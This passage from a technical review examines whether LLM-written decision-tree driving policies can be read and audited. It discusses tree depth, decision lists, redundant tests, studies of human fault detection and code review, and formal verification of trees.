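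These measurements are useful only if the programs are comparable. A policy often appears in code as a single line, `policy.predict(s)`, which hides all the calculations. One policy may process many numbers at once on specialised hardware while another takes one step at a time, but a person working through the policy gets no benefit from the hardware. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy by writing it out as plain Python, with every operation in sequence. One of their examples, a policy that drives a weak car up a hill, unfolds into three weighted sums of the car's position and speed, followed by comparisons to find the largest. Before unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same measurements even when one was many times larger than another. This contradicts earlier user studies, in which a tree's size affected how easily people understood it.

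Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate expert networks on simple control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. They compared ordinary trees, trees whose tests use weighted sums, purely linear policies and small neural networks. Trees were more interpretable than networks when the researchers measured interpretability by time per action. When they measured it by program size, a network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters, which agrees with Lipton's argument about deep trees.

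No type of policy gave the best balance between interpretability and performance on every task. Whichever measurement Kohler and colleagues used, a network did best at landing a spacecraft and a tree did best at the video game Pong. On some tasks, such as the game Seaquest, which has 180 inputs, none of the small policies reached the target score. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how interpretable a good policy could be. Good driving policies may likewise be harder to interpret when they take more of the surrounding traffic into account.

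The measurements are useful for comparing thousands of policies, but they are crude substitutes for testing with human readers. For example, renaming `s[0]` to `gap_to_car_ahead` makes a program longer, so it scores worse on size, although almost anyone would find it easier to read. The measurements also don't account for people getting tired or misreading a "less than" sign. Kohler and colleagues support their method by showing that it leads to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, but they did not test whether people struggle with the particular policies that score badly.

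### What carries over to trees from a language model

People should be able to trace an action faster through a small LLM-written tree than through a network, and probably more accurately. The final step should be easier than in the ICCT study, because the path ends in a named action, not a formula to calculate. These expectations assume that the tests are simple comparisons and not calls to other functions, such as `is_safe_enter` in the driving programs of Ma and colleagues. Code that loops over all the nearby cars would also be harder to trace, because the number of steps would depend on the traffic. Kohler and colleagues say such loops would complicate their own method, because the unfolded program would change length from one moment to the next.

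A language model's tree might be easier to understand than the trees in these studies, mainly because its variables have names. None of the studies compared named inputs with unnamed ones, so this is still a guess. Answers to the Ms. Pac-Man questions suggest that names matter little for tracing a decision through a tree, which people can do with meaningless numbers. Names probably matter more for understanding what a rule is for, or for predicting how the car will behave in a kind of traffic that nobody has yet described in numbers.

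Variable names can also mislead. In the invented function in the previous section, `left_gap` is the distance to the next car ahead in the left lane, but a reader could easily think it also covers cars approaching from behind. That reader would still predict LANE_LEFT correctly from the numbers, but would be wrong to assume the lane was clear.

A correct trace also predicts only one decision. Predicting half a minute of ADRD's driving takes 30 traces, and each new observation depends on how the other drivers have reacted. A person who can trace every action may still need a simulator to find out where the car ends up. No participant in these studies had to predict a whole drive.

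Size is the more serious problem. Zeng and colleagues' trees for dense traffic are much larger than their simplest ones, and the trees in the ICCT study were probably no more than four tests deep. People may well be able to trace an action through a large tree if each test is clear, but these experiments provide no evidence that anyone can keep a whole large tree in mind. Removing unnecessary branches helps a little. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes a cart-pole tree that was cut from eight leaves to six and performed as well as before. It also recommends user studies, because researchers do not yet know whether the difficulty of understanding a tree depends mostly on its number of leaves, its depth or something else.

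## When a tree is too deep to read

Zeng and colleagues give the sizes of three of their trees. All three drive aggressively on a four-lane motorway, but each was built for a different traffic density, a simulator setting for the number of vehicles per length of lane. From the lowest density to the highest, the number of nodes (normally the tests and the actions) rises by only a third, but the depth more than triples. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the number of nodes.

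| Density | Nodes | Branches | Depth | Branches in a true tree | Possible depth with two branches per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 49 | 56 | 10 | 48 | 5 to 24 |
| 1.00 | 61 | 60 | 12 | 60 | 5 to 30 |
| 1.25 | 65 | 68 | 34 | 64 | 6 to 32 |

Zeng and colleagues explain that in denser traffic the language model has to make finer distinctions between situations to keep the car both safe and aggressive. At a density of 2.00, the conservative tree is shallow and simple. The aggressive tree is deeper, they say, because a car driven aggressively is more likely to crash and the language model adds conditions to deal with the extra danger. These explanations are plausible, but the table has only one tree per density. A language model can write quite different code each time it gets the same prompt, so the jump from 12 to 34 may be partly due to chance.

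Zeng and colleagues do not report the sizes of the trees that earned the paper's driving scores at traffic densities of 2.00 to 3.00. They compared tree sizes in lighter traffic so that the policies would be largely free of collisions during training. The scored trees could be even deeper than the ones compared, or shallower if they came from a conservative prompt.

### The shape of the deepest tree

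In a tree, exactly one branch leads into every node except the top one, so a tree with n nodes has n − 1 branches. Only the tree for density 1.00 fits this rule. The other two have eight and four branches too many. Zeng and colleagues do not define their counts, so the extra branches may not be a mistake. Some paths may rejoin, for example because several tests lead to the same "slow down" box, which would make the diagram a flowchart and not strictly a tree.

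The depth of 34 is also too large for a tree with 65 nodes. If every test has two branches and no paths rejoin, the tree has 32 tests and 33 actions, so no path can have more than 32 tests.

Rejoining paths would solve this problem too. With two branches per test, 68 branches means 34 tests, and a depth of 34 means a single path runs through all of them. The other 31 nodes would be actions. The policy would be nearly one long chain, in which the car checks a condition, acts if it holds, and otherwise moves on to the next. This is a reconstruction from three numbers, and it could be wrong if depth is defined differently. Counting the tests in the function for density 1.25, in the project's public code, would settle the matter.

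One would also expect a chain from the way ADRD writes its trees. The simplest way to code the Planner's ranked tactics is to check them in order. After a crash, the Planner's prompt allows it to add a new tactic to the old ones, so the list can grow with each repair.

### Rules that depend on every earlier rule

At five seconds per test, a person could read a chain of 34 tests in just under three minutes, but it is harder to know when each rule applies. The thirtieth rule applies only when the previous 29 did not. If it is "when the gap ahead is over 40 m, speed up", the reader has to remember 29 kinds of exception to know when the car will speed up. Suppose each earlier rule has two conditions, so that it can fail either because the first is false or because the first is true and the second is false. The car could then reach the thirtieth rule through 2²⁹, or about 537 million, combinations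 of failures. Most of these would be impossible because their conditions contradict each other, but the reader has to work out which ones.

Even a very short chain can mislead. In this invented example, gaps are in metres and the closing speed is in metres per second.

```
if left_gap > 30 and closing > 3:  change to the left lane
elif gap < 15 and closing > 3:     slow down
elif closing > 3:                  slow down
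else:                              carry on
```

Suppose the gap ahead is 12 m, the closing speed is 4 m/s and the left gap is 10 m. The rule about a 15 m gap applies, so the car slows down. The 15 m limit doesn't affect the outcome, because the next rule would have slowed the car at any distance, although a reader would naturally conclude that it slowed down because the car ahead was less than 15 m away and getting closer. The left gap does affect the outcome, even though the rule that applied doesn't mention it, because the car would have changed lane if that gap had been 40 m.

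Computer scientists call an ordered set of rules like this a decision list. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, give several abstract examples of the same trap. They also prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any change to the input would change a list's answer, so no known method is fast for every list. For an ordinary decision tree, a computer can always answer this question quickly. The NP-completeness result is about the worst case, and each explanation for the lists in their experiments took only a fraction of a second to compute. The result is still a good reason not to expect people to find the answer by reading a list.

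An alternative is a decision set, in which the rules have no order. Each rule states its full condition, as in "if the closing speed is over 3 m/s and the left gap is 30 m or less, slow down", so a reader can check it without looking at the others. However, two rules with different actions may apply at once, or no rule may apply. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec proposed a method for learning such sets in 2016. According to Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, their method checks for overlap only among the examples in the data, so the rules can still conflict in a situation that the data doesn't contain. For a car, such a situation is likely to be rare and possibly dangerous. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev knew of no rigorous method for learning a set that gives exactly one answer for every possible input.

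REINS uses a neural network to resolve such conflicts, so the rules alone no longer determine the action. Writing out the full condition for every rule in a 34-test chain would avoid both problems, but the later conditions would be very long.

### Tests that make no difference

Ordinary trees have a milder version of the same fault. Consider a policy that slows the car if the gap is short or the closing speed is high:

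```
if gap < 25:          slow down
else:
    if closing > 5:   slow down
    else:             speed up
```

With a gap of 40 m and a closing speed of 7 m/s, the car slows down. The path to this decision checks that the gap is at least 25 m and that the closing speed is over 5 m/s, but at this closing speed the car would slow down at any gap. A smaller tree can't fix this, because the policy depends on both quantities and needs both tests.

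A path through a decision tree can contain any number of redundant tests, as Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*. If a chain checks 34 separate reasons to slow down and only the last one applies, the other 33 tests on the path are irrelevant. They also found redundant tests in trees that special software had made as small as possible.

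Marques-Silva and Ignatiev measured how common redundant tests are in trees and lists that standard software had learned from public datasets. The trees that one of the programs produced had a maximum depth of 6 or 8. In the worst datasets, an average of about 60% of the tests on a path had no bearing on the answer. For lists, the figure was about 50%. They also examined a tree that other researchers had published for diagnosing coronary artery disease. Its longest paths have 19 tests, and on one of these paths at least 10 tests are redundant.

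Izza and colleagues conclude that trees are not interpretable if that means giving short explanations. That standard is rather strict for an audit. A path with unnecessary tests still leads the reader to the correct action, and an explanation that is too long does less harm than a false one, such as the 15 m gap in the earlier example. But an expert investigating why a car braked may waste an hour on a gap threshold that had nothing to do with the braking.

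A computer can quickly strip the irrelevant tests from an explanation without changing the policy. In the heart-disease example, an expert could then read nine conditions or fewer instead of 19. The methods work on a tree or list of plain tests, so an engineer would first have to convert any Python code that contains loops or calls to other functions.

### What a count of tests leaves out

*Code Evolution for Control* prints part of a spacecraft-landing policy that a language model wrote. The code has clear comments, and a reader can easily see that it sensibly lowers the limit on falling speed as the craft descends. The main engine fires when the craft is falling faster than 1.0 at high altitude, 0.5 at medium altitude and 0.2 near the ground, in the simulator's units.

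The code doesn't include reasons for its particular numbers, though. A craft falling at 0.8 fires its main engine at a height of 0.59 but not at 0.61. Perhaps the boundary at 0.6 is well chosen, or perhaps the language model guessed it and the test landings happened to go well. The reader can't tell which from the code and has to test other values.

Some programs are hard to follow even though they contain few tests. *EvoSignal* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes programs for traffic lights. At each junction, the program calculates a priority for every signal phase (a group of movements that can have a green light together) and picks the highest. Leaving aside a final step that keeps the values in range, the priority of phase k is

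s_k = q_k + g r_k,

where q_k is a score based on traffic at the junction, r_k is an adjustment for the surrounding network and g controls how much the adjustment counts. The program computes these scores from other computed quantities, such as the "pressure" of traffic and the load on the roads downstream. To predict one decision, a person has to calculate the priority of every phase.

The main program in *EvoSignal* also records how long ago it last requested each phase, and gives extra priority to phases that have waited a long time with many vehicles queued. Because the same traffic can get a different signal depending on what happened earlier, someone with the complete code and the current traffic still can't predict the signal without that record.

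ADRD's function receives only the current observation, which makes this problem less likely, but it could still occur because a Python function can store values between calls. A call to a helper function such as `is_safe_enter` also counts as one test, however much code the helper contains.

### How programs grow during revision

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, measured how code changes when language models revise it repeatedly. They collected 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four systems and five language models. In the 59 runs on mathematical problems, the best program at the end typically had 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program and 1.70 times as many numerical constants, which a reader would have to take on trust. In the other 62 runs, on programming-contest problems, the programs were already large at the start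 and stayed about the same size.

About 30% of the lines the language models added exactly matched lines that an earlier revision had deleted, typically five rounds before. If the same happens with driving policies, an expert who has seen the language model delete a dangerous rule can't assume that the rule won't come back.

These systems keep many candidate programs and build on the promising ones. The final program was typically only four to six revisions from the starting one, because most other revisions were abandoned. ADRD appears to keep revising a single policy, so more of its repairs may accumulate in the finished tree. *Code Evolution Graphs* (2025) is a closer comparison because it includes systems that keep one program and try one new version at a time. Those programs grew steadily more complex. On two tasks, the more complex programs also performed better, so some of the growth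 was probably useful.

*LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) reports that language models tend to write overly long code when they revise methods for fitting formulas to data, and that the extra length can stop the methods from improving. Controlling the length made the code easier to interpret and the search for better methods more effective.

The evidence that a longer search leads to simpler code comes from one paper and is weak. *Code Evolution for Control* reports that raising the number of requests to the language model from 45 to 200 cut its landing policy from 80 lines to 59 and improved its landings. But the paper's own results list 30 to 50 lines for the shorter runs, which would mean that the policy grew.

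The general pattern makes it less surprising that a driving tree would grow long after repeated repairs, although none of these programs drives a car and the measurements don't include ADRD.

### Smaller policies and their cost

The easiest way to get a smaller tree from ADRD is to ask for a conservative driver, but the car will then overtake less and spend more time behind slow traffic. An engineer could also put a maximum depth in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues note that different constraints lead to trees of different complexity, but they don't test a depth limit.

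Paleja and colleagues tested how a tree's size affects its score in their spacecraft-landing task, where a score above 200 counts as a success. They varied the number of leaves and the number of inputs in each leaf's formula. With eight leaves, the average score was 190.1 when each formula used one input, 258.4 with two, 275.8 with three and 300.5 with all eight. With two-input formulas and between two and 32 leaves, larger trees did only slightly better. A tree with fixed engine settings instead of formulas needed 32 leaves to score 192.4, about the same as the eight-leaf tree with one-input formulas.

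A little arithmetic thus replaced three-quarters of the leaves. ADRD's trees have no formulas at their leaves, but a test could contain one. Suppose the car should slow down if it would reach the car ahead in less than 4 seconds. If the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is an input, the tree needs only one test. Otherwise, it has to divide closing speeds into bands, each with its own gap limit. For speeds up to 10 m/s, five bands of 2 m/s need four tests to find the band and five more to check the gap. If each limit is set for the fastest speed in its band, the car would still slow down up to 8 m too early. A computed quantity makes the policy easier to read if the reader already knows what it means, as a traffic engineer would with time to collision.

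On the simulated I-94 motorway, extra leaves did not reliably make the car safer. Over ten test drives with one-input formulas, the car attempted 14 unsafe lane changes with a two-leaf tree, 30 with four leaves and 9 with eight. With two-input formulas, it attempted 7 with two leaves and none with four. Ten drives are too few for a firm ranking, but a very small tree can evidently handle this task. However, reinforcement learning had adjusted those trees to drive as well as possible at a fixed size. A language model that has to stay under eight leaves might drop the exceptions that prevent crashes.

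A policy can also be shortened after the language model has written it. *DiSciPLE* (2025), a system that writes programs to analyse scientific images and maps, simplifies every new program before scoring it. Removing code that never affects the action, such as the rule about a 15 m gap in the four-line example above, doesn't change how the car drives. But that rule may be useful as a backup. Without it, if someone later raised the limit in the next rule from 3 to 5 m/s, the car would no longer slow down when it was 12 m behind another car and closing at 4 m/s.

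Finding the smallest possible tree is more ambitious. Izza and colleagues point out that the general problem is NP-hard. The resulting tree would still contain redundant tests, and it might put its tests in an order unrelated to the tactics, which would make it harder for an expert to compare the two texts.

Another option is to stop adding rules early, then adjust only the numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of their mathematical runs, kept the structure fixed and used a standard optimisation method to try 24 sets of constants for each. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared with the final program of the run, the tuned program was at least as good. Tuning could therefore have matched many of the later revisions. It could also work well for driving thresholds, although numbers that suit one simulator may not suit real traffic. A similar mismatch appeared in the contest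 problems, where two of the four systems produced programs that did better on the public tests but worse on hidden ones in at least 30% of the problems scored.

Finally, engineers can divide a long program into modules. *EvoSignal* has the language model write three separate parts, which measure the traffic, score the phases and adjust for the surrounding network. A version with one undivided block of code scored about as well in its best run, but its average was lower and its results varied more. Each version had only three runs, and nobody tested whether people understood the modular programs better. The modules do make some things easier to find. In one of the selected programs, for example, the network part makes no adjustment, so a reader can skip it.

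A driving policy could similarly have one function that decides whether a lane is safe to enter and another that chooses among the safe lanes. An expert could then check the safety function without reading 34 tests in order. This works only if the policy must call that function before every lane change. If the language model responds to a crash by adding a rule that returns LANE_LEFT directly, the car can change lanes without the check.

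## Whether experts find the dangerous rule by reading

A person can predict what a policy will do and still not notice that it is dangerous. The small tree in the first section moves the car to the left lane when the gap ahead is under 25 m and the nearest car ahead in the left lane is over 30 m away. Suppose these distances are 18 m and 42 m, and a van in the left lane is 15 m behind the car and travelling 10 m/s faster. The tree moves the car left, and the van reaches it in 1.5 seconds unless one of them changes speed. Anyone who follows the tests can predict the lane change correctly without considering the van, because none of the tests involves it.

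Suppose the language model had written `l < 30` by mistake. The car would move left only when another car was close ahead in that lane. A careful reader would probably catch this, because the test makes no sense. The missing check for traffic behind is harder to notice, because the reader has to know everything a safe lane change requires and compare the tree with that list.

Fault detection means finding a dangerous situation like this by reading the policy. It is harder than prediction because nobody tells the reader which situation to look at. Zeng and colleagues did not test whether experts can detect faults in ADRD's trees, so the best evidence comes from people who read other kinds of rules.

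### Judging whether a set of rules is safe

The most relevant experiment is in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023). STL stands for signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating how something may move over time. It combines comparisons such as x < 5 with time limits and operators for "always" and "eventually". An invented example is "always stay left of column 5, and eventually, between steps 10 and 20, be in row 3". A robot can take any route that satisfies this specification.

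The robots in the experiment played capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without being caught by red players, who never moved. Participants saw a starting layout and a specification, and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because some plans that satisfied it would lose. Each of the 62 participants first worked through a tutorial with practice questions, then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60, and earned money for each correct answer. The specifications were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols, and appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

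This is much closer to an audit than the ICCT study was, because participants had to consider everything the rules allowed instead of calculating the result for one given input.

On average, they answered 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would score about 50%.

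The format of the specification had no significant effect on accuracy, nor did its length or nesting. Participants tended to prefer the English text. They disagreed most about the tree, which some found the easiest format and others the hardest. The study could have missed a modest effect, but its results don't support the idea that people find more faults when they see the rules as a tree.

Participants were also right more often than wrong when a specification was valid but, worryingly, wrong more often than right when it allowed the blue team to lose. Both effects were large (Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, was 0.82 and −1.12). Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An auditor could easily do the same with the small driving tree by picturing a slow lorry ahead and an empty left lane, then concluding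 that the rule works. Some of the bias may come from the scoring, though, because participants who realised that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit.

Familiarity with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) correlated weakly with accuracy (ρ = 0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The other 49 were slightly more confident when right, but the difference was too small to be useful. Thirteen people are too few to say much about experts in general. Still, a safety manager should probably not take an expert's confidence as evidence that a policy is safe.

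Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable. They found 25, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

The 45% figure is not an estimate for driving trees. A tree fixes one action for each observation, while a specification leaves the robot a choice of many plans, so the tree's reader has less to imagine. But a driving auditor must imagine what other drivers might do, whereas the red players in the game stood still. The participants were also new to the game, but a traffic engineer has seen thousands of lane changes. The tendency to approve seems more likely to carry over than the exact score, because it fits a known pattern in which people take longer to process negative information and tend to avoid the effort.

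### Working through examples

Siu also worked on a follow-up with Rohan Paleja, who led the ICCT work. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people find more faults if they have to work through examples. The researchers gave 55 people a similar game and reduced the possible answers to two, valid or invalid. Each participant judged ten specifications, which were longer than before (43 to 97 symbols) but used English words for the logical operators.

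One group only read the specifications. Two other groups had to draw routes for the robot before answering. They needed three winning routes that obeyed the specification to answer "valid", or one losing route that obeyed it to answer "invalid". In one of these two groups, software rejected any route that broke the specification.

The readers got 62% right, the group that drew routes without feedback got 66%, and the group that drew them with feedback got 67%. These differences were not significant, although all three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. Without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification, so many people were reasoning from examples that the rules did not allow.

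This time there was no significant bias towards approval, perhaps because the choice of answers was simpler: participants no longer had to say why a specification was invalid. However, when people wrongly approved an invalid specification, the routes they had drawn were more likely to obey it than when they correctly rejected one. They had understood the constraints well enough to find winning routes but had missed the losing one. The exercise may have encouraged this mistake, because three winning routes feel like evidence that the rules are safe, even though a single losing route would prove them unsafe.

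One participant had the better method of imagining that the robot wanted to be caught and then checking whether the specification would prevent it. An auditor could read a driving tree in the same way. For each path that ends in a lane change, the auditor would try to think of traffic where every test on the path passes but the lane change still causes a crash. The van in the opening example is quite easy to find this way. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or recruiting people who already do so professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers, but haven't tested either idea.

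Understanding a single rule is easier. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic, a related language in which statements are either true or false at each step. When asked to translate formulas into English, 29 researchers got 15% wrong, and two groups of students got 23% and 24% wrong. These error rates are well below the 35% and 55% in the two capture-the-flag experiments. The comparison is rough because the participants and tasks were different, but it fits the idea that a person can understand each rule and still misjudge what the rules allow together.

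Greenman and colleagues found more errors in the other direction, when people wrote formulas from English sentences. Researchers got 28% wrong and students 47%. The most common mistake was leaving out an "always", so that a requirement meant to hold forever applied only at one moment. The project began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic at a research talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some of the logic, noticed.

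In another part of the study, people judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found that people were right significantly more often than wrong in every comparison except one, which involved sequences that broke the formula. This is a weaker version of the approval bias, and all of these people had studied the logic.

### Safe and unsafe trees on the same motorway

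Paleja and colleagues' driving results suggest that a dangerous tree and a safe one can look much the same. On their simulated stretch of I-94, they counted an unsafe lane change whenever the car tried to enter a lane with too little room ahead or behind, or a lane that did not exist. The table adds their three neural networks to the trees from the previous section. The score is the average reward per drive.

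| Policy | Parameters | Score | Unsafe lane changes in ten drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 2 leaves, one-input formulas | 15 | 879 | 14 |
| Tree, 2 leaves, two-input formulas | 23 | 900 | 7 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, one-input formulas | 33 | 859 | 30 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, two-input formulas | 49 | 911 | 0 |
| Tree, 8 leaves, one-input formulas | 69 | 872 | 9 |
| Small network | 46 | 907 | 13 |
| Medium network | 862 | 901 | 0 |
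| Large network | 71,426 | 897 | 3 |

Both four-leaf trees have three tests, and a person could copy either onto an index card. One attempted three unsafe lane changes per drive, and the other attempted none. The inputs covered the cars behind, so the unsafe tree had the information it needed.

A reader who rejected the unsafe tree for using too few inputs would probably reject the safe one as well. On any path through the unsafe tree, at most three of the 19 inputs affect the steering (two in the tests and one in the formula), which seems too few for a safe lane change, but the maximum in the safe tree is four. To tell the trees apart, the reader would have to work out whether each formula could ever steer the car into an occupied lane. Paleja and colleagues found the difference by running the policies in the simulator, and they did not test whether a person could have found it by reading.

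The overall score would not have revealed the problem either, because the unsafe tree scored only 6% less than the safe one, even though training penalised unsafe lane changes. An engineer had to count the unsafe manoeuvres separately to find the fault. The network with 862 parameters made no unsafe lane changes, though it is far too big for anyone to check by hand.

These results don't show that networks are safer. The small network did worse than most of the trees, and the largest network was the only policy with a recorded collision. The simulator brakes to prevent real collisions, so the researchers counted any deceleration above 10 m/s² as one. Ten drives are also a small sample. If unsafe lane changes occur independently, a policy that averages three per ten drives still has about a 5% chance of making none in ten. Reading could in principle find a fault that occurs too rarely to appear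 in ten drives, so it is worth doing as well as testing.

### People reviewing code that an AI wrote

ADRD's trees are Python functions, so research on code review is relevant too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, and in others it contained either a fault that made automatic checks fail or a silent fault that passed them.

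Participants readily identified faulty code when the failure was visible, but they often missed silent faults and remained very confident. Some ran only generic checks or never produced evidence that would have exposed the fault, and others misinterpreted the evidence they had. In earlier interviews, one regular user of AI admitted not looking at much of an agent's work "unless it is not working".

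The LangProp researchers also found their program's faulty rule after the car had visibly failed to move. A rule that changes lanes without checking behind shows no visible fault until a fast vehicle happens to be in the next lane.

Reviewers also miss omissions in ordinary software. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes an AI-written file of 163 lines that passed its automatic tests and won a developer's approval. A more structured review then found two serious faults, one of which was that a list of permitted programs lacked five common AI tools. Checking each entry on the list would not have revealed this. This is a single case, but the fault is of the same kind as the missing check for the van.

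Reviewers may not slow down for faulty code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of how people review code labelled as AI-written, cites an earlier experiment in which whether the code was correct had no effect on total review time. Participants' eyes also rested for shorter periods on code with less nesting, which suggests that it took less effort to read. If so, a deep tree written as nested tests would take more effort to read than a long chain of `elif` rules.

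### Driving functions written by GPT-4

*On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software* (Nouri, Andersson and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Volvo Cars and two universities in Gothenburg, came closest to studying the review of LLM-written driving code. GPT-4 wrote Python functions to make a car swerve into another lane when braking can't prevent a crash. A simulator tested each function in seven scenarios and reported any failures to GPT-4, which could then correct its code once.

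In three scenarios, another car cuts in and brakes, at 40, 80 and 120 km/h. It is only 0.4 seconds ahead when it starts braking, while a skilled human driver needs about 0.75 seconds to react. Two more scenarios add a vehicle that blocks the left lane, either standing further ahead or driving alongside. The last two test whether the car stays in its lane when it has no reason to leave.

GPT-4 made 20 attempts at the function, each with a first version and a correction. Only two of the 40 versions passed all seven tests. The first success came in the thirteenth attempt, when a correction raised the number of tests passed from four to seven. GPT-4 did better with adaptive cruise control, a simpler function with far more published examples, where 11 versions passed. GPT-4 is well behind today's models, so these pass rates are weak evidence of what a language model would write now.

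The choice of tests is a more lasting concern. None of the seven test descriptions includes a fast vehicle approaching from some distance behind in the lane the car is about to enter, so a function that checks only ahead and alongside might pass them all. A reviewer who saw it pass all seven tests would be falsely reassured, like the participants who missed silent faults in the coding experiment.

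Nouri and colleagues also interviewed 11 specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, at two carmakers. Earlier research had found that people often fail to understand AI-written code or judge whether it is correct. Three specialists who had reviewed such code disagreed, and one said it was easier to understand than code written by people. Three others agreed that reviewing and fixing it takes too much effort, but thought human-written code was no easier to review. None of the specialists considered AI-written code unnecessarily complex, but they insisted that people must review and test any code meant for production.

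These informed opinions usefully counter the idea that AI-written code is always messy. But the interviews did not include a test with planted faults, so we can't tell from them how many dangerous rules the specialists would have found. Clear code might even make a reviewer more willing to approve it.

According to Nouri and colleagues, generated driving code has to go through procedures such as code review, verification and validation under ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctions in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. The software part of ISO 26262 recommends formal inspection more strongly as the risk increases and calls for coding rules that keep complexity low, but it does not set a maximum depth for a decision tree. Nouri and colleagues add that developers need to divide safety-related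 software into modules to make review easier.

A short LLM-written tree fits this process better than a network, because an inspector can read it line by line and record a judgement on each rule. A tree with a chain of 34 tests would be harder to defend as simple. Either way, the missing check for the van breaks no coding rule, and an inspector could complete the procedure without noticing the omission.

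### Checklists, paired tests and AI reviewers

People who favour readable policies can fairly reply that experts can audit a tree with a checklist, which can turn an omission into something to look for. One item might be: "For every path that ends in a lane change, find the test for vehicles behind in the new lane." The small tree has only one such path, with two tests, so a reader would see in seconds that this test is missing. In a deep tree, a computer could do the same search. A neural network has no separate paths to search, so a reader can't check it this way.

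The checklist can only catch omissions its author thought of. A rear-view check is an obvious item, but it is harder to know whether to include checks for a motorcycle between lanes or a car two lanes away that is about to move into the same gap.

Pairs of test cases can help find faults that a checklist misses. An engineer keeps the scene the same except for one thing that ought to matter. In the opening example, the van could be 15 m behind in the first case and 150 m behind in the second. The tree changes lane both times, so the van's position has no effect. This method works equally well on a neural policy, so it isn't an advantage of readability. But once the pair has exposed the fault, the engineer can read the tree to confirm that the check is missing for every van at every distance, while two tests of a network show only what it does in those two cases.

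Showing people examples has some support, though not yet a measured gain in detection. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that generates examples of what a formula allows. The researchers used it while writing formal definitions of dangerous traffic situations, and it helped them find where a formula differed from what they meant, even though they were trained in logic. Hurley and colleagues recommend that software find edge cases and show them to the reviewer. Their participants had to invent the examples themselves, which may be why the exercise helped so little.

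AI reviewers can be very good or useless, depending on the fault. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports experiments in which AI models reviewed short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Some bugs were textbook errors, such as a loop that stops one step too soon. Others were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. For example, one function marked an aircraft as due for maintenance only when it had passed its limits for both flying hours and flights, although passing either limit should have been enough. Across four models from three families, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how clear the convention was from the code.

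The invented `on_step` function in the second section has a similar "and". It reacts only if the gap is under 25 m and the closing speed is over 3 m/s. If a car is 5 m behind another and closing at 2 m/s, the function does nothing, and the car hits the other 2.5 seconds later if neither changes speed. The tactic also requires both conditions, so comparing it with the code would not reveal the problem. To find it, a reviewer, human or AI, has to know what the car should do at 5 m. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that some faults specific to a field are still difficult to fix automatically and need a person.

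Several reviews find more defects than one review does. In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a single review session found 57% of the defects in five of the project's own files and documents, while a panel of three reviewer personas in separate sessions found 84%. If three reviewers each found 57% and their misses were unrelated, together they would find about 92%. The panel's lower figure suggests that the reviewers tended to miss the same defects, although five items are too few to be sure. In the same project, three Claude models of different strengths reviewed one 417-line file under the same written procedure, and all three reported the same three most serious faults. But the models graded the severity themselves, and nobody had an independent list of the faults in the file.

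It would therefore make sense to have a driving tree reviewed by an AI from a different model family than the one that wrote the code, and to give the reviewer the checklist and the intended driving rules in writing. Most current models would probably detect the missing check for the van, because driving manuals mention this check. They are less likely to assess correctly whether 30 m is enough room on a wet road, and a human reviewer may also need measurements to judge that.

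## What a machine can prove about a tree and about a network

Reviewers and simulators can check only a limited number of situations, while formal verification covers a whole range of inputs at once. A program tries to prove that a stated property holds for every input in the range. It either succeeds, finds a counterexample (an input for which the property fails), or runs out of time. Zeng and colleagues report no proofs about ADRD's trees, so the evidence here comes from other trees and from neural controllers.

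### Dividing the inputs into boxes

If every test in a tree compares one input with a fixed number, each leaf corresponds to a box, which is a set of ranges with one range per input. Paleja and colleagues explain how to find all the boxes in a single pass. The program starts at the top of the tree with a box that contains every possible input. At each test it cuts the range of the tested input at the threshold and sends one part down each branch. The small tree in the first section, where g is the gap ahead, c the closing speed and l the gap to the next car in the left lane, gives four boxes:

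| Action | g | c | l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the left lane | under 25 | any | over 30 |
| Slow down | under 25 | any | 30 or less |
| Slow down | 25 or more | over 5 | any |
| Speed up | 25 or more | 5 or less | any |

An engineer can prove that no input with g under 25 makes the tree speed up, because the only box that leads to speeding up contains no value of g under 25.

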